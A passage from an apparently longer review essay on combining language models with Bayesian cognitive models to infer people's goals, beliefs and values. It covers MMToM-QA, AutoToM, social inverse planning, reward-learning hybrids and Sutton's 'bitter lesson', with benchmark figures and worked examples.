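Most of the computation in inverse planning goes into running the planner. In *MMToM-QA*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a language model in place of the planner. They wrote 600 two-choice questions about simulated videos of a person searching a home for everyday objects. In one video, Emily walks past a wine glass on the kitchen table, opens and closes a cabinet, and heads for another. The two choices are that she is looking for a cupcake or a wine glass.

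Their method, BIP-ALM, first turns the video and a written description into lists of facts and actions. A small language model then estimates how probable each action would be under each answer. If both goals were equally likely at the start, the odds between them are

$$\frac{P(g_1 \mid \text{actions})}{P(g_2 \mid \text{actions})} = \prod_t \frac{P(a_t \mid g_1, b_t, s_t)}{P(a_t \mid g_2, b_t, s_t)}$$

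where $s_t$ is the situation at each step and $b_t$ is what the person believes about where things are. (The full version also compares beliefs.) Suppose that walking past the glass has a probability of 0.6 for someone who wants a cupcake and 0.1 for someone who wants the glass. If Emily's other actions are equally probable either way, the odds are six to one in favour of the cupcake.

With Meta's LLaMA 2 (7 billion parameters) as the language model, BIP-ALM answered 76.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 93.0% for people. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4V, working alone, scored 44.0%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two choices. When the person in the question had opened a container and closed it again without taking anything, GPT-4V was right only 4% of the time, which suggests a consistent mistake. Jin and colleagues suspect that it picked something inside the container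 as the goal, although the person had just seen that object and left it there.

The comparison wasn't quite even, because the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 2 on 1,000 videos from the same simulator. But BIP-ALM still beat GPT-4 when LLaMA 2 wasn't fine-tuned, and a video model fine-tuned on the same videos did no better than chance. The researchers also report that BIP-ALM generalised to videos in which three people controlled the character in new apartments.

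This is still a narrow test. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that the questions only cover someone looking for objects, and that researchers have tested BIP-ALM only on multiple-choice questions. The answer options supply the list of goals, and that list is what went wrong in the grocery case.

### Letting the language model choose the variables

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose both the hypotheses and the structure of the cognitive model. In one example, a florist named Kavya sees some fresh roses. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange them into a bouquet. The system then works in steps to determine whether she believes the roses are fresh.

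1. The language model extracts the observable facts and puts them in order.
2. It proposes the smallest model that might answer the question. Here that includes the state of the roses, what Kavya saw and what she believes.
3. It suggests a few possible values for each hidden variable and discards the improbable ones.
4. It estimates each probability in the model, and Bayes' rule combines them.
5. The system scores the model by how certain the answer is, minus a small cost for each hidden variable.

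The system measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 0.693 for an even split between two answers and 0 for complete certainty. The smallest model gave an even split for Kavya. After a penalty of 0.04 for its hidden variables, it scored −0.733, below the threshold of −0.693, so the system added her goal and her action. Suppose that someone who thinks the roses are fresh would start arranging them with probability 0.9, and someone who thinks they are damaged would do so with probability 0.1. Kavya's action then raises the probability that she thinks they are fresh to 0.9, the entropy falls to 0.325, and the system accepts the larger model. If extra variables don't help, the system looks at an earlier moment in the story.

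The table compares this system, with OpenAI's GPT-4o doing the language model's work, with two language models on their own.

| Test | GPT-4o alone | Gemini 2.0 Pro alone | AutoToM with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi (short stories about false beliefs) | 77.0% | 71.9% | 88.3% |
| BigToM (everyday stories) | 82.4% | 86.3% | 86.9% |
| MMToM-QA (searching a home) | 44.0% | 50.8% | 75.5% |
| MuMA-ToM (several people interacting) | 63.6% | 62.2% | 81.4% |
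| Hi-ToM (beliefs about beliefs) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Average | 63.4% | 65.8% | 80.9% |

The largest gain came on the household searches, which involve long sequences of actions and so come closest to everyday behaviour. On the everyday stories, the system was barely better than Gemini alone. On Hi-ToM, GPT-4o reached 71.0% with only a prompt to take the character's perspective, so most of the gain there didn't require Bayes' rule.

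Models that the researchers specified by hand averaged 82.7%, only slightly better than when the language model chose the structure. Letting the language model choose made the method more general. BIP-ALM, whose structure is fixed, scored only 33.9% on MuMA-ToM. *MuMA-ToM* (2024) had to introduce a new method for these questions, which added variables for social goals and replaced hand-designed symbols with plain language.

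The 17-point average lead over GPT-4o may no longer hold for newer language models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro are both more than a year old, and neither is a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering). *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) tests two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on the text version of the household questions. It also uses language models of up to 405 billion parameters within inverse planning, and finds that larger ones do better, especially when a small model trained on household behaviour guides them. Stronger language models can therefore improve the hybrid as well as end-to-end predictors. In the test with living actors and moving objects, newer models' scores varied widely, so progress since then has probably been uneven.

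AutoToM's scoring rule favours models that give confident answers, even when those answers are wrong, as the two-goal model's was for the errand. This weakness matters more for inferring values than it does in the roses example. AutoToM would have accepted the two-goal model without looking for another explanation. The language model might have listed paid deliveries as a possibility at the start, but the scoring rule would not have prompted it to.

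Errors in the estimated probabilities can also build up. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the language model sometimes misjudges probabilities when several hypotheses are similar. If it overstated the probability of every action under one goal by 20%, the odds after twenty actions would be wrong by a factor of 38.

### What else could they have done?

An action is informative only in comparison with the alternatives. In earlier inverse planning experiments, researchers usually listed the alternatives themselves, which is easy in a maze and hard in ordinary life. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, have Meta's Llama 3.3 70B list them. It reads a short story about two people, suggests a few things they could have done instead, and rates every action for how well it achieves their goal, how much effort it takes, and how exposed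 it leaves them to each other. A fixed cognitive model then does the inference, using

$$U(a) = w_v\, d\, g(a) - w_e\, \text{effort}(a) - w_d\, \text{risk}(a)\,(1-I)^{\gamma}$$

Here $d$ is how much the two people want the outcome, $g(a)$ is how fully the action achieves it, and $I$ is how intimate they are, from 0 to 1. The weights $w$ and the exponent $\gamma$ are fitted to people's judgements. The last term represents discomfort, which is zero when $I = 1$.

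Suppose two people bite from the same burrito when they could have fetched a knife or gone without, and the odds are even at first that they are close friends rather than new acquaintances. With made-up weights, the probability that they are close rises to 0.90 if the knife was nearby, but only to 0.80 if it was far away, because convenience then also helps to explain the sharing. The grocery case is similarly ambiguous. If the woman lets herself into her neighbour's house with her own key, they may be close, or he may be unable to get to the door.

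In six experiments, 1,554 Americans judged how much the people in such stories wanted something, how close they were, or how hard the alternative would have been. The model's predictions for stories left out of the fitting correlated with average judgements at about 0.99. The correlation was still 0.98 when the researchers applied the weights from the food stories to stories about things like sharing a bed or disclosing a salary. These are averages over many people and stories, which removes most of the disagreement between individuals. Chen and colleagues also added one refinement after seeing where their planned model fell short.

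The full model was compared with two simpler cognitive models, one without discomfort and one with only discomfort. Neither could reproduce the whole pattern, so people do seem to weigh relationships against desire and effort. The comparison doesn't show whether Llama would have done just as well without the cognitive model. Because the characters were fictional, agreement with people's judgements can't show that those judgements were right.

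### Theory inside a learner

Other researchers start with a learner and add theory to it, most simply by using a theory's prediction as one of the learner's inputs. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) does this with BEAST, a theory in which people compare gambles by combining a best estimate of each gamble's payoff with a few imagined outcomes. The learner can then use BEAST's accurate predictions and correct the others.

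With BEAST as its only behavioural input, the learner predicted choices between gambles with known odds about as well as the average choice of 17 other people facing the same problem (an "equivalent number of observations" of 16.75). The paper advises anyone with limited data to start from a good descriptive theory, because better theories tend to lead to better final predictions.

A theory can also generate training data. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) trains language models on 20,000 artificial problems labelled with BEAST's predictions, then fine-tunes them on people's choices. The first stage gives the models something like a population-level prior, although it comes from a theory rather than from observing a population.

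Designers can also require a network to identify a person's goal before it acts. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who is putting books into a box and asks a robot, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" By the sixth of its nine layers, the paper's transformer has to predict what the person wants the robot to do, such as hand over a certain book. The remaining layers choose the robot's actions. Models with this extra step succeeded 64.5% of the time on average, beating both networks that went directly from instruction to action and GPT-4 with step-by-step prompts, which is far larger. Wan and colleagues could train the extra step because their simulated tasks come with the right answer, which records of the woman's errands lack.

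### Finding what a theory leaves out

Networks can also help diagnose a cognitive model. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues had 862 people choose repeatedly among four options whose point rewards drifted over time. They started with the best of many Q-learning models and replaced its parts one at a time with networks. The table shows how often each version predicted the choices of 86 people whose data the researchers had not used in training. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

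| Version | What it can use | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Best Q-learning model | The chosen option's estimated worth and latest reward, and the last choice | 60.6% |
| Networks in place of its formulas | The same information | 60.8% |
| Context added | Also the estimated worth of the other options | 65.4% |
| Memory added | Flexible memories of past rewards and past choices, kept apart | 68.3% |
| General recurrent network | Everything, with no separation | 68.3% |

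Replacing the formulas with networks improved almost nothing, and the network learned nearly the same rule as the original formula, so the formulas were not the problem. The model lacked information about the other options and the past.

The full hybrid also reproduced habits that the Q-learning model got wrong. If an option had paid more the second time than the first, people tended to stay with it, as though they expected the rise to continue. The Q-learning model did the opposite, because a higher earlier reward raises its running average. One variable in the network's memory seemed to track how strongly a person responded to the size of rewards at that point in the game. This variable also predicted how quickly people responded, although the training data contained no response times.

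The hybrid predicted people's choices as well as the general network did, and it is much easier to interpret. But Eckstein and colleagues fitted one model to everyone, so the results are more informative about how people learn than about how individuals differ. They point out that networks of this kind can detect such differences from earlier choices, and that this may explain part of the improvement over Q-learning. Every player also had the same goal, to earn points, so none of the models had to infer what a player wanted.

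### Descriptions that people can read

Some hybrids describe a person in ordinary sentences, like the notes that Shaikh and colleagues' model writes about phone users. The user can read these notes and correct false ones, an advantage they share with cognitive models. But the notes don't include a rule for how a trait leads to actions, so it isn't clear how much evidence supports a particular note or what would count against it. One remedy would be to treat each note as a hypothesis and update its probability with every new action, as in inverse planning.

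Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words*, keep more of the cognitive model. They used recordings of 400 older adults in Hong Kong describing how they would move around a supermarket to buy the ingredients for a dish. A language model converted each description into steps on a map. The cognitive model then estimated how consistently the person chose good steps, which is the role of $\beta$ in noisy rationality. Separately, it used speaking time, length, turns in the conversation and pauses to estimate how much effort each stretch took.

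In tests with simulated shoppers who differed in both respects, the method distinguished two groups almost perfectly, even though their totals for time and speech were matched. When the researchers classified the real participants' cognitive status, the method's estimates added some information to other measures.

This separation could help an assistant that observes the woman's shopping avoid mistaking slowness for reluctance. But Kang and colleagues give every participant the same reward function, so someone who wandered through the shop because she enjoyed it would appear to choose badly. The method can't recover participants' values because it measures how well they pursue a goal the researchers set.

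### The bitter lesson

In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI systems, and that general methods using more computation keep overtaking those systems. His examples include chess, Go and speech recognition. If the same pattern holds for inferring human values, hybrids of the two approaches may be useful only until predictors improve.

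The reward-learning experiment gives his argument some support. The general network predicted new people's choices about eight percentage points better than the best hand-built model, and its lead grew as the researchers added training data. The hybrid caught up only after they had removed most of the restrictions. *AutoToM* also fits the pattern, since it performs nearly as well as hand-specified models even though a language model does most of the specification.

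A predictor can learn from other people's choices, which weakens the defenders' argument that built-in structure is needed because there will never be much data on any one person. The general network predicted the choices of 86 people without being trained on data from any of them. Scarce data is a bigger problem when the situation is new, as it was for the random forest trained on too few gambles.

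In such cases, structure can help a system learn more from a few examples. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) taught a robot tasks such as putting utensils upright in a pot in order of size, using one to three demonstrations. A vision-language model proposes short programs that describe what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. A planner then scores how sensible the demonstration would have been under each program, and the model uses the scores to propose better ones. In new layouts with new objects, this method's success rate exceeded that of planning with a vision-language model alone by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 after three. However, a demonstrator is trying to make the goal clear, unlike the woman with the groceries, who is only trying to get them delivered.

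It also matters which situations the few observations come from. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) simulated people who differed in how far ahead they planned and how much they could remember. They found that some puzzles revealed these differences much better than others, and no single puzzle was best for every purpose. Similarly, one week in which the neighbour doesn't need groceries could reveal more about the woman's motives than another year of deliveries. A cognitive model can help identify such a week in advance, because it predicts what she would do under each explanation.

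A better reply to Sutton is that values are never directly observed. A chess program wins or loses, so more computation can be directed at winning. A system that infers values has no equivalent score, only later actions, questionnaire answers and people's opinions of the result. More data will improve its predictions of these, but won't let it distinguish between values that lead to the same behaviour.

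That doesn't show that hybrids choose correctly. In the work described here, a simulator, an experimenter or the average judge supplied the right answer, which was a goal, a belief or a habit of learning. To infer values, a hybrid would also need to estimate how often people with a given value adopt each goal. A language model could produce these estimates in seconds, but researchers would first have to check them against the goals of people whose values they had measured in some other way, given how often language models followed style rather than values in Ashkinaze and colleagues' benchmark.
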